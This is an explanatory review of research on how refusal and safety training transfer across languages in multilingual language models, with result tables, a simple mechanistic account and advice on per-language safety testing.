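Avoiding toxic words and refusing a harmful request are different tasks, and Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which refusal training transferred poorly across languages. Still, according to *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025), the internal signal for refusal is largely shared across languages. In *Turning the Spell Around* (2025), strengthening a safety signal taken from English prompts made models refuse more harmful requests in Arabic, and a signal taken from Arabic prompts did the same in English.

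In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) used DPO to restore refusal in versions of Llama 3.1 that no longer refused reliably, with training data in different mixtures of 12 European languages. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that received an unsafe answer.

| Training data | 8B, all languages | 70B, all languages | 70B, Slovenian |
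|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.38 | 67.93 | 73.29 |
| English only | 2.52 | 5.12 | 19.80 |
| Every language except English | 2.13 | 2.01 | 4.17 |
| All 12 languages equally | 3.52 | 0.47 | 1.47 |

Training on English alone removed more than 90% of the unsafe answers in both models. In the 70B model, though, the remaining rate was far higher in Slovenian than in English, where it was 0.05%. Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that English training isn't enough. The 70B results support this, but in the 8B model English training did slightly better on average than the balanced mixture.

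The balanced set also had more data than the English set, with 34,668 examples compared with 2,889, so the comparison can't separate the effect of more languages from the effect of more data. Using a balanced set of 2,889 examples divided among the 12 languages would separate them.

The starting models may also make transfer look easier than it is. They had learned to refuse before someone undid that training, and they may have kept some of that ability in several languages. English examples could then reactivate it instead of teaching it anew.

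### Why safety training transfers unevenly

A shared neuron can respond differently to training in two languages because it receives different inputs. Suppose that a neuron computes w · x from the residual stream x, and that an English training step changes its weights by −c · x_en, where c is a positive number. For a Hindi prompt with the same meaning, the neuron's input then changes by

−c (x_en · x_hi)

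If both vectors have length 1, the dot product is their cosine similarity. Hindi then changes 90% as much as English when the similarity is 0.9, and 30% as much when it is 0.3.

The results for mGPT fit this account. Li and colleagues measured how often they could use its internal representation of a sentence to identify the English translation from a set of 200. This accuracy correlated at 0.73 with the reduction in toxicity, so it accounts for about half of the variation in that reduction between languages. Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech improved least and also had the least training text of the 17 languages, so the study can't separate the effect of the amount of text from other differences.

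Low-resource languages may connect even more weakly to the shared signal. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports that prompts in these languages are only weakly linked to the model's English representation of harm, although this evidence is correlational. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) reports that the refusal signal estimated from Bashkir or Tajik is too weak or noisy to be useful.

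Grammar may be another reason. Gidi and colleagues suggest that knowing when languages share circuits could help predict when alignment methods will transfer, and Boguraev and colleagues found less transfer between languages with less similar grammars. Neither study tested safety. Recognising a harmful request is much the same in any language, so grammar may matter mainly in the earlier layers, where the model interprets the request.

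Translated training data can also miss harms specific to a culture. More English examples wouldn't necessarily help with these, even if the model represented both languages perfectly.

Several groups have tried to improve a model's weaker languages by training the parts that languages share. In *Who Transfers Safety?*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained only neurons important for safety in English, using English examples and their translations. This improved safety in the other languages while changing less than 0.6% of the parameters. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) applies a similar idea to whole pathways. On one test, the share of unsafe answers in languages with less training text fell from 49.5% to 10.8% in one comparison and from 37.8% to 5.7% in another.

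These results don't yet show that the shared parts caused the improvement. In the experiments of Nur'aini and colleagues, random heads did almost as well as circuit heads, so safety studies also need a comparison with randomly chosen parts. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) presents a method that doesn't depend on locating safety neurons. Training on four languages with this method also improved safety in six others, whereas competing methods left Swahili and Javanese poorly protected.

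### Deciding what to train and what to test

A developer who fine-tunes a multilingual model in one language should expect its behavior in other languages to change too. Tests should therefore cover every language the model supports, including English when the training data are in another language. Each language's results should be checked separately, because a model that gives unsafe answers 5% of the time overall can still give them 20% of the time in Slovenian.

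Comparing the model's representations of a few hundred translated sentences takes little compute and can identify languages that may benefit less from fine-tuning in English. It can't replace a safety test, since it leaves about half of the variation in mGPT unexplained. For the weaker languages, adding some training examples is more reliable than assuming English will be enough.

Training a small number of weights is a sensible first attempt when general abilities matter. Finding a circuit may be worth the effort, and Sun and colleagues' search and analysis took only about four hours on one GPU. But a developer should also compare the results with those from training an equal number of random heads and from carefully tuned training of the whole model. If these do just as well, the circuit may still explain how the model works, but it isn't needed to choose which weights to train.
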